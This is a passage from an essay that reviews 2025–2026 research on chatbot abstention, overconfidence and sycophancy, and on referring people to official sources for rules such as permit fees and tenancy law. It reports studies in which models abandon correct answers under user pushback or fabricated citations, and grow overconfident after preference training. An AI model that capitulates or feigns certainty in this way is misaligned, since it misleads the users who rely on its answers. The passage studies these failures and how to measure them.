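Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that has rewarded any answer over none. That fits the view but is too strong as a general statement, because the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models short factual questions at several stages of their training. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, set at t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When it also told them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent.

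Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models had responded to the offered phrase rather than to the stakes. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot is accounting for the risk of being wrong.

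Larger models may do better. Moon cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty rose, though not in the way that would have earned the most points. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Training with the penalty

Penalizing wrong answers during training works better than just telling the model that they will be penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. With no deduction, the model got 11.4 percent of problems wrong and almost never said "I don't know". A deduction of 1 point cut wrong answers by nearly half, to 6.25 percent, while the model still solved 87.6 percent of the problems, about one percentage point fewer than before. This result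 is the strongest evidence for the view that training rewards guessing.

Higher penalties made the model abstain more and solve fewer problems. With a deduction of 10 points, wrong answers fell to 2.75 percent, but the model abstained on 34 percent of problems and solved only about 63 percent. On a set of logic puzzles, a deduction of 20 points produced a model that abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how training gets stuck at that point. The training method compares several replies to the same question, and when all of them are abstentions, they earn the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

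A single penalty for wrong answers also doesn't suit every question. Someone curious about parking fines may welcome a guess, while a tenant facing eviction needs near certainty. Kalai and colleagues had suggested that one model could serve every confidence threshold if the prompt stated which threshold applied. Early attempts to train such a model failed or had weak effects, and Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that small models lack the capacity to adjust in this way.

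*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the usual training algorithm scales scores. The algorithm takes a group of replies to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point deduction has the same effect on the model as a 1-point deduction. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model rarely learned that the threshold mattered.

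They dropped the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not dominate. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model responded to the threshold. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. So the incentive can work, although the model still fell short of the 90 percent requested.

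Rare facts remained a problem. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger of the two models fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that was never right would have fallen short by 45. The larger model abstained more than a conventionally trained one, but it could barely separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. A question about a town's permit fee is more like these questions than like competition mathematics.

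### Why wrong answers sound sure

Kalai and colleagues note that graders reward precise guesses over expressions of doubt. A test that asks for a date gives credit for "September 30" and none for "sometime in autumn", so a model that doesn't have the answer scores best by guessing a specific date. For the permit fee, "$137" can earn the point, but "probably between $100 and $200, depending on the size of the shed" can't, although the second reply is more useful to someone who doesn't know the fee.

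The graders make this worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how rewarding length and confidence over accuracy pushes models towards making up detailed answers. Model judges tend to rate longer answers higher even when they contain errors, and often pass a fluent answer that is subtly wrong. A hurried grader is likely to accept an answer that, as in the case of the tenant's email, cites a real section number and explains it competently.

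There is also direct evidence that post-training increases overconfidence. Moon compared four families of open models before and after preference training, the stage at which a model learns to prefer the better of two replies. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an older example from OpenAI, in which the probabilities GPT-4 gave its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training.

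The tone of an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right. Much of that tone probably also comes from the source material, since statutes, council websites and advice pages state rules flatly. A model that imitates them will state a wrong rule just as flatly.

### Whether models can tell what they don't know

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can distinguish, to some degree, its wrong answers from its right ones. One way to check is to ask how confident it is, as Wang and colleagues did on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89 percent, which missed its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, stated an average confidence of 51 percent and was off by 48 points.

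Wang and colleagues nevertheless think the stated figures contain useful information that the models don't use. They applied the scoring rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from −0.80 to −0.12, on a scale where abstaining earns 0. On questions this hard, most of the gain came from giving fewer answers. All the scores stayed below zero, so each model would have done better by never answering.

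Moon found a stronger signal by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and recording the probability it gave to "yes". After adjustment against questions with known answers, this probability picked out 46 percent of the questions, and the models were right on 71 percent of those. When they had to answer every question, they were right on between 35 and 61 percent. The adjustment did not work reliably on new kinds of questions. When Moon tuned it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that deliberately included obscure subjects, the models scored worse at t = 0.75 than if they had always abstained. A developer who tunes a chatbot's caution on common questions may likewise find that it works poorly on questions about county deadlines.

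Different measures of confidence can also contradict each other. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of them through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. When the user repeated a question, the model's accuracy stayed flat, but its stated confidence fell while the probability it gave to its own wording often rose. Given the option to abstain, the model did so more often when it was wrong. It abstained on 94 percent of the questions it had answered incorrectly both before and after one repeat, but also on 62 percent of those it had answered correctly both times.

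### How training spreads agreement

To teach a model to be helpful, developers have people, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two replies to the same message. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely. On this view, if the people choosing like to be agreed with, the model will learn to agree.

The classic evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. According to Tran's summary, they found sycophancy in the assistants then on the market and traced it partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) have since explained how the effect grows. If preferred replies match the user's opinion even somewhat more often, a reward model (a model trained to predict which reply people will prefer) can learn to favour agreement in general, and further training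 then amplifies the effect.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) complicates this account. The study examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and disputed each answer with eleven different messages, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time after it.

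The preference data contained no examples of a model giving up a right answer when challenged. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of roughly 260,000. The data also did not favour agreement in general. Preferred and rejected replies endorsed the user's stance about equally often, roughly 6 percent of the time. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false claim by the user, that reply was the preferred one in about one case in ten.

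The cause was which models had written the replies. In half of the data, every preferred reply came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected reply came from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate as the tiny one. Training on this half alone produced a capitulation rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the tiny model's replies the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' capitulation rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

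The trained model had apparently picked up its teacher's habits from text that showed no trace of them. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples made no difference, so a developer can't solve the problem by deleting bad examples. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing the preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by choosing from a large pool. Tülu 3, whose developers used such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during preference training.

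These results support the claim that training causes models to give in when challenged, but not the simpler claim that training rewards them for it. The study tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so larger chatbots may develop this tendency differently. It also counted only changes from right answers to wrong ones. A model that keeps its right answers 99 percent of the time may keep its wrong answers just as often when the user is correct.

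### What the developers ask for

The leading developers already oppose both habits in their published rules. In the 2025 versions of the *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to express uncertainty where it would affect what the user does, ranked a confident wrong answer below no answer, and told them not to change their position merely to agree with the user. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to be open about how confident it is and to avoid sycophancy.

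Such documents describe what the developers want, and a model follows them only as far as its training succeeds. OpenAI already had its rules on uncertainty when it released ChatGPT-5.1 in November 2025, and that model never declined to answer in the German test.

### What better incentives can't supply

If developers did everything this view recommends, a model would abstain when asked about the permit fee instead of inventing a figure. That would help someone about to pay the fee, but they still wouldn't know how much it was. The training by He and colleagues left knowledge of obscure facts roughly unchanged. When their larger model had to answer every SimpleQA Verified question, it got 8.3 percent right, compared with 9.4 percent for the conventionally trained version.

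Tran's experiment is more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers to 81 trivia questions and stuck to them when asked again. Repeating the questions further corrected two of these errors, and starting a new conversation or giving the model the option to abstain corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. A sentence retrieved from a document collection corrected 67 to 76 percent of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12 percent if it didn't. The model needed the missing fact, as proponents of retrieval would expect. But it also readily accepted plausible wrong answers from the user, so the source of the fact has to be right.

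Outdated rules are harder still, because the model may have good grounds for its confidence. In the tenant's case, the model had learned only from pages that listed a signed letter as the requirement. If its developers had penalised wrong answers using questions from before the cutoff, they would have marked "a signed letter" correct every time. The model would then be well calibrated about the law as of 2024, but would still confidently give the wrong answer about a notice given in February 2025.

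To abstain there, the model would have to detect that the question's date falls after its knowledge cutoff and that the rule is the kind that changes. Developers could train for this with questions about amendments that took effect after the cutoff, rewarding answers that express uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did decline some of the German questions, so this is possible. The best reply such a model could give the tenant from memory is that a signed letter used to be necessary and that the current text of section 574b needs checking.

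## The view that changing an answer can be right

A user who disputes an answer may know something the model doesn't, such as the contents of a letter from the council or an amendment that took effect after the model's training data ended. On this view, the user's objection is evidence, and a model that weighs it may be right to change its answer. A test that counts every changed answer as a fault measures the wrong thing, because a model could get a perfect score by never changing an answer, even a wrong one.

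The argument for changing an answer is stronger for rules than for most subjects, because the person disputing the answer is more likely to know something the model doesn't. For example, someone who disputes a permit fee may have recently paid it.

### How much a dispute should count

A dispute should lower a model's confidence more when users dispute wrong answers much more often than right ones. Suppose users dispute 10 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, and a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence, 90 of which are right. Users would dispute 9 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 60 percent of the disputed answers would be right. In this case, the model should become less sure of a disputed answer but keep it while checking.

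Now take 100 answers of which the model is only 60 percent sure. Users dispute 6 of the 60 right answers and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so just 6 of the 30 disputed answers are right. The model's confidence should fall to 20 percent, and it should stop presenting the answer as correct. In general,

confidence after a dispute = c × r ÷ (c × r + (1 − c) × w)

where c is the confidence before the dispute, r is the share of right answers that users dispute and w is the share of wrong ones. At the rates above, any answer that started below about 86 percent is more likely wrong than right once a user has disputed it.

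That doesn't establish the right answer. If the question was whether an email is enough, only one other answer is left. But if the question was about the permit fee, the remaining 80 percent of the probability may be spread over dozens of amounts, and the original figure may still be the best single guess. The model should then withdraw its claim and look up the fee, because another number would only be another guess.

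The calculation assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate, but models are often greatly overconfident. If a model reports 90 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time, its confidence should fall to 20 percent after a dispute.

It also assumes that users dispute all right answers at the same rate, but they have more reason to dispute answers they don't like. If tenants dispute 40 percent of the right answers that go against them and 60 percent of the wrong ones, a dispute should lower the model's confidence only from 90 to 86 percent. If a misconception is common enough, users will dispute right answers more often than wrong ones, so a dispute should raise the model's confidence.

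Repeating an objection adds very little evidence, because a user who writes "No, that's wrong" a second time usually has the same grounds as the first time. A model that counted the second message as fresh evidence would lower its confidence in its answer from 90 percent to 60 after the first message, and then to 20 after a mere repetition.

### Naming an alternative or a source

A user who says "It's $150" gives the model more evidence than one who says "That's wrong", because few people would guess the right fee by chance. But the figure may come from last year's schedule. When a rule changes every year, users' most common wrong answer is probably the old value, so a model should be more careful with a figure it recognises from an earlier year.

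Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured how much naming an answer affects small open models. In one experiment, the user disputed the model's answers to 82 multiple-choice questions, either without naming an option or by adding "I think the answer is" and a letter. The user named a wrong option if the model had answered correctly, and the correct option if it had not.

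For Qwen2.5-3B, naming a wrong option raised the share of right answers that changed to that option from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. Naming the right option raised the share of wrong answers that changed to it from 12 to 78 percent. Qwen3-4B did better, since naming the right option raised its corrections from 14 to 42 percent and it gave up hardly any right answers either way. So even a small model can assess a named alternative instead of simply adopting it.

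A challenge that cites a source can count for more than a bare dispute. Suppose users cite an official letter when disputing 1 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If a model was 90 percent sure of its answer, its confidence should then fall to 23 percent, and it should abandon the answer. But the model receives only the user's description of the letter. If users misread or make up letters often enough to cite one against 5 percent of right answers, the model's confidence should fall only to 60 percent, as it would after a bare dispute.

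### Four ways to count

Suppose a user disputes N answers, of which R are right and W are wrong. The model gives up *a* of the right answers and corrects *b* of the wrong ones. It also replaces *c* wrong answers with other wrong answers. There are four things to measure:

- share of answers changed = (a + b + c) ÷ N
- capitulation rate = a ÷ R
- correction rate = b ÷ W
- net change in accuracy = (b − a) ÷ N

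(The second is a capitulation rate only if the pushback offered no good reason to change.)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After pushback, it changes 20 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 percent of its wrong ones. It loses 14 right answers and gains 9, which leaves 65. If it made no other changes, it changed 23 percent of its answers. Another model that also started with 70 right answers could change 23 percent by losing 3 right answers and correcting 20 wrong ones, and it would end with 87. The share of answers changed therefore can't show whether pushback helped or harmed.

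The net change has a weakness too, because it depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If the first model had started with 40 right answers, it would have ended with 50 at the same two rates.

The result also depends on which answers users dispute. The worked case assumes that they dispute all 100, as a test script typically does. If they instead dispute 10 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, they challenge 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones. With the same capitulation and correction rates, the model loses 1.4 right answers on average and gains 5.4, so it ends with 74. That is a gain of four points, compared with a loss of five when users dispute every answer. This is the best argument for the view, though it depends on users really disputing wrong answers more often than right ones.

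### SycEval's 58 percent

A test's headline result can depend on how it counts changed answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They then disputed the answers with four rebuttals of increasing strength. The first was a plain objection, the second added a claim of expertise, the third added a justification and the fourth added a made-up citation.

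Their headline figure is that the models showed sycophancy in 58 percent of cases. That total includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one (43.5 percent of cases), which they call "progressive" sycophancy, and changes from a right answer to a wrong one (14.7 percent), which they call "regressive". About three quarters of the changes were therefore improvements. People still quote the total as if it showed how often the models wrongly gave in. An AI-generated podcast episode, My Weird Prompts' *When AI Caves*, for instance, says the models gave in more than half the time.

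Fanous and colleagues calculated the 14.7 percent from all 15,345 responses that they could grade, including those that followed a wrong first answer, so it isn't a capitulation rate either. A capitulation rate divides by the right first answers alone. The published figures give only a minimum for that rate. Since 43.5 percent of the responses corrected a wrong answer, at most 56.5 percent can have followed a right one. The capitulation rate was therefore at least 14.7 divided by 56.5, or 26 percent. By the same reasoning, the models corrected at least 51 percent of their wrong answers.

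The models gave up right answers more readily than the 14.7 percent suggests, but they ended up with more right answers than they started with. The plain objection led to the most corrections, and the made-up citation led to the most changes from right to wrong. This is a problem for the view that changing an answer can be right, because a citation ought to carry more weight than other kinds of pushback.

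A later paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), traces sycophancy through the stages of a model's training. It uses SycEval but scores only changes from right to wrong. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, because a combined figure varies with the share of questions the model first got wrong.

### The FIGS critique

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that SycEval gives two opposite behaviours the same label. Their own benchmark has a rule for each. A model breaks "Resist Pressure" if it drops a well-supported position just because the user insists, and "Update with Evidence" if it keeps a position after the user has supplied good reasons to revise it.

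They reran 400 SycEval questions with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and examined its replies to the strongest rebuttal. When GPT-4o graded the answers, as in the original study, 93 of the 400 appeared to change between right and wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, only 40 did, and the two graders agreed on just 29 of these changes. Much of the apparent sycophancy therefore came from the grader.

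The FIGS judge, which reads the whole exchange, cleared 20 of Gemini's 40 cases, and the researchers checked these by hand. In 9, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In the other 11, it kept its right answer, but the grader marked the second version wrong because of its wording or format.

Pulipaka and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Luna gave up a right answer in the 20 cases that the judge did not clear, but this doesn't fit their own counts. Gemini recorded only 19 changes from right to wrong, and the 11 grading errors must be among those, which leaves 8. On that reading, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up a right answer on about 2 percent of the questions.

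They also tried a different count, from the SYCON Bench benchmark, which records how often a model switches sides during a conversation. In 55 conversations where the user brings valid new evidence partway through, it recorded a switch in 25. The FIGS judge passed 14 of those 25, in which the model had rightly revised its position.

These results support the complaint about counting every change as a fault, but the nine corrections in the SycEval rerun each followed a rebuttal with a made-up citation. A model deserves credit if it reworked the problem and found its mistake, but not if it accepted the citation and happened to be right. A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish these cases. Pulipaka and colleagues argue only that a reversal isn't always a fault, not that SycEval mismeasures reversed answers.

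### Accepting right suggestions and resisting wrong ones

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests this distinction with 600 multiple-choice questions from eight subject areas. If the model's first answer is right, the user pushes back in three separate ways: expressing doubt, saying that an expert or textbook disagrees, and suggesting a particular wrong option. If the first answer is wrong, the user suggests the right option. Each message comes in three wordings.

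The main score, selectivity, is the share of wrong answers the model corrects after a right suggestion minus the share of right answers it gives up after a wrong one. A model that always accepts the user's suggestion scores zero, and so does one that never changes its answer.

In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) reanalysed the results for Sinha's seven models, leaving out 45 questions with faulty answer options. The table gives their figures in percent. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how many percentage points accuracy would change if users made a wrong suggestion about every right answer and a right suggestion about every wrong one.

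| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 8 | 80 | 72 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 19 | 82 | 63 | −12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 5 | 59 | 54 | −2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73 | 48 | 100 | 52 | −8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68 | 10 | 43 | 34 | +7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 4 | 32 | 28 | +4 |
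| Mistral 7B | 63 | 62 | 76 | 13 | −12 |

GPT-4o-mini would have ranked first on a test of capitulation alone, although it rejected about two thirds of the right suggestions. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up nearly half of its right answers, but a test of correction alone would have put it first. Nee and colleagues also tested a small model, SmolLM3-3B, that accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its correction rate was 100 percent and its selectivity was zero.

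Selectivity can also mislead, because it weights the two rates equally even when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 comes second on selectivity but loses 12 points of accuracy, because it had many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. That figure assumes that users make a wrong suggestion whenever the model is right. If they made wrong suggestions about only 10 percent of its right answers and right suggestions about 60 percent of its wrong ones, the model would gain almost two points.

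The scores of the most accurate models are also uncertain, since these models made few mistakes to correct. The correction rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is based on 78 wrong answers, many of which came from asking the same question again. All seven models are now out of date, so the results are more useful for comparing measures than for choosing a chatbot.

In SycoBench-600, right and wrong suggestions look alike and neither comes with a reason, so the model can tell them apart only by what it already knows. A high score therefore suggests that the model partly knew the right answer and recognised it when the user named it. If a council changed its fee after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model could not recognise the new fee in this way.

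### Training a model to hold firm

The choice of measure also affects how models behave, because developers train them to do well on what they measure. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep right answers when a user disputed them without evidence. They then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one.

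For three of the models, the training reduced capitulation on all four sets of questions but made them worse at using evidence on three of the sets. In the starkest case, on a set of claims to verify, Llama 3.1 8B's capitulation rate fell by 33 percentage points and its correction rate by 54. Training for both goals together reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, capitulated fairly rarely to begin with, and the training made it capitulate more.

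*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a similar effect. After training to ignore hints about the answer, models followed correct hints much less often, and the drop was about as large as for wrong hints. A developer who counted only how often models gave in would have seen a clear success in both studies.

### What a model can do with a challenge

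The case for changing an answer is weakest when the user offers no new evidence or argument. People write "Are you sure?" out of caution as well as disagreement, so the question is little evidence of whether the answer is right. For example, if users ask it after 30 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, a model's confidence in its answer should fall only from 90 percent to 87 percent.

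A challenge can still be useful if it makes the model check its work. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) disputed models' answers to arithmetic problems and compared the replies with those to the same request without the dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh working in 15 percent of its replies without pushback and in 70 to 91 percent after most of the politely worded challenges. When it reworked the problem, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only the share of answers changed would miss this difference between the models.

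Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" about a rule is most useful when the chatbot can look the rule up. A model can solve an arithmetic problem again from the question alone, but a question about a permit fee doesn't include the information needed to check the answer, and a model that answered from memory can only consult the same memory. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared models that could go back to the source text with models that had kept only an incomplete record of it. When asked "Are you sure?", the first group worked the answer out again, while the second repeated the wrong value or abstained.

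Current models also seem to need less encouragement to change their answers than the view implies. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on their own benchmark. With an ordinary system prompt, the models broke the "Resist Pressure" rule in an average of 33 percent of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, but they never broke "Update with Evidence". In these conversations the models gave way too easily and showed no sign of stubbornness. Most of the conversations were about personal and professional advice, so the rates may differ for tax or tenancy questions.

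When a user claims to have a letter, the model can ask for its text, date and sender. This is worth doing partly because models respond differently depending on how users present evidence. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-8B corrected 54 percent of its wrong answers when the user presented a passage as a reference note, but only 40 percent when the user presented the same passage as their own opinion.

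The model still can't establish that the letter is genuine, but it can check whether the letter covers the right place and period, and compare it with the official text if it has it. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, leading models that had the original source resisted a fabricated source or a persistent user in 90 to 100 percent of trials, while a model with 8 billion parameters did so in at most 27 percent. Even an honest and accurate user may not settle the question, as the two versions of the tenant's email case showed.

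## The view that chatbots should refer people to official sources

Supporters of referral want chatbots to say less about rules, admit when they are unsure, and send people to the office that makes or applies the rule. A council, for example, can establish whether a user's letter from it is genuine, which a chatbot can't do. The strictest version of this view is that a chatbot should be closed, as critics of New York City's MyCity chatbot demanded. A milder version is to limit which questions it answers, as the UK government does with GOV.UK Chat.

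One of the main supporters of this view is the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that tested 11 models on questions about government services. It concluded that "no advice is better than bad advice" on such questions, and that people need to be told about the risk of errors and who can give them the answer. But it doesn't want chatbots to stop answering, since it expects them to improve and wants the government to make its pages easier for them to use.

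### Errors that nobody reports

The best argument for referral is that a wrong answer about eligibility can go unnoticed. Someone who follows bad advice about a spreadsheet soon sees that the formula fails, but someone who reads that they don't qualify for a benefit doesn't apply, so no official ever sees the case or explains the mistake. In one of the Open Data Institute's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave a person caring for a child whose parents had died an answer that wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who had died. A carer who believed this would go without the money and have no reason to check again.

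Other mistakes cost money directly. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, an error that could lead a parent into needless legal proceedings. In *Can you trust AI*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, ChatGPT accepted a user's false statement that the yearly allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, was £25,000, when it is £20,000.

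A wrong answer can also cause someone to miss their chance to vote, which nobody can put right after election day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study reported by the American broadcaster NPR. The study found that 5.9 percent of chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October 2026 contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

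People also tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, according to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and cited in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. They overlook signs of an error or assume that the system knows better than they do.

### How CitizenQuery-UK works

The Open Data Institute's evidence comes from CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers from them. The model wrote each question for an invented person of a given age, education, income and region, in a style based on real posts in online forums. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions,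 while four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500 because of limits on access. All the models answered from memory.

A small classifier first removed the abstentions. Another model then split each remaining answer into single claims, and a model judge decided whether the facts in the reference answer supported each claim. The score combines two measures:

- precision = supported claims ÷ claims in the answer
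- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference contains 10 facts and a chatbot makes 20 claims, 8 of which the judge accepts. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its score is 0.53. A short answer that leaves out most of the facts has low recall, and a long one with many unsupported claims has low precision.

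The table gives the results when the models saw no sample answers first. The surplus is the average number of claims in an answer beyond the number of facts in the reference.

| Model | Abstained (%) | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Surplus claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
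| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

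### Good answers and very bad ones

The typical answer scored well, but scores varied widely between questions. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, although the middle half of its scores fell within a range of about 0.1. It could have produced these figures by scoring near zero on about one question in seven and near its median on the rest. It abstained on only one question in 500, so it must have answered nearly all the questions on which it scored worst.

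This pattern is the benchmark's best support for referring people to official sources. People would learn to distrust chatbots if every answer were mediocre, but someone who has had six good answers has little reason to doubt the seventh, even if it is wrong.

The abstention rates are weaker evidence than they look. The classifier wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, so only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly higher than the classifier's error rate. An answer that also recommends consulting an expert doesn't count as an abstention, so the models may have referred people to an office far more often than the table suggests. Rarely abstaining is also not a fault in a model that is usually right, and the published prompt didn't mention that models could abstain.

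### Scores that look too high

The high scores are hard to reconcile with the length of the answers. One sample reference answer, on booking a driving theory test, contains about 14 facts when split finely. If that is typical, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained about 31 claims each. If each fact could support only one claim, the judge could accept at most 14 of the 31, and the score could not exceed 0.63.

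Claude's mean score was 0.87. Even with perfect recall, that requires a precision of at least 0.77, or about 24 accepted claims out of 31. One-to-one matching could produce that score only if the reference contained about 57 facts, but the average reference answer is 499 characters long.

Repetition explains some of the difference. Majithia and colleagues noticed that the longest answers included tables and repeated information, and one fact can support several versions of the same claim. The judge probably also accepted claims that were compatible with the reference but not supported by it. Its decisions differed little from those of human annotators in a check of 100 outputs, but those outputs also had to cover two other stages of the process. The score didn't penalise long answers as its designers intended.

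The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models under test. It came third, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a larger Llama model came second. Majithia and colleagues warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers. The smaller sample for the OpenAI models also makes the ranking less certain.

The scoring also counts a true claim as unsupported if the reference doesn't include it, so a low score doesn't prove that an answer was wrong. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 87 percent of the claims were right.

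The reference answers have faults. A model wrote all 22,066 pairs, and three people checked a sample of 100. One of the three pairs printed as examples concerns an employer who can't afford to refund an employee's tax. The supposed employer is under 18, and the reference answer says that the money usually arrives within three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details. Gov.uk also changes constantly, so the benchmark will mark a model down for giving a newer rule. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge these changes and plan regular updates.

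Majithia and colleagues adjusted the instructions so that the reference answers would not send people to other authorities unnecessarily. This makes the questions easier to mark, but a chatbot that replies "Ask your council, because the rule varies" will make few claims that match the reference. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a referral would have served the person better.

### Does saying less help?

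The Open Data Institute reports that models became less accurate when researchers made them more concise, which seems to count against telling chatbots to say less. Majithia and colleagues showed 11 models three sample exchanges before each question. Six of the models then gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower.

The drops were small, between 0.01 and 0.05, and a shorter answer can lose recall even if everything in it is true. The experiment also changed more than length, because the sample exchanges gave the models a style and format to follow. It shows little about how a chatbot would do if it stated only what it was sure of and named an office to contact for the rest.

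### The same questions every day

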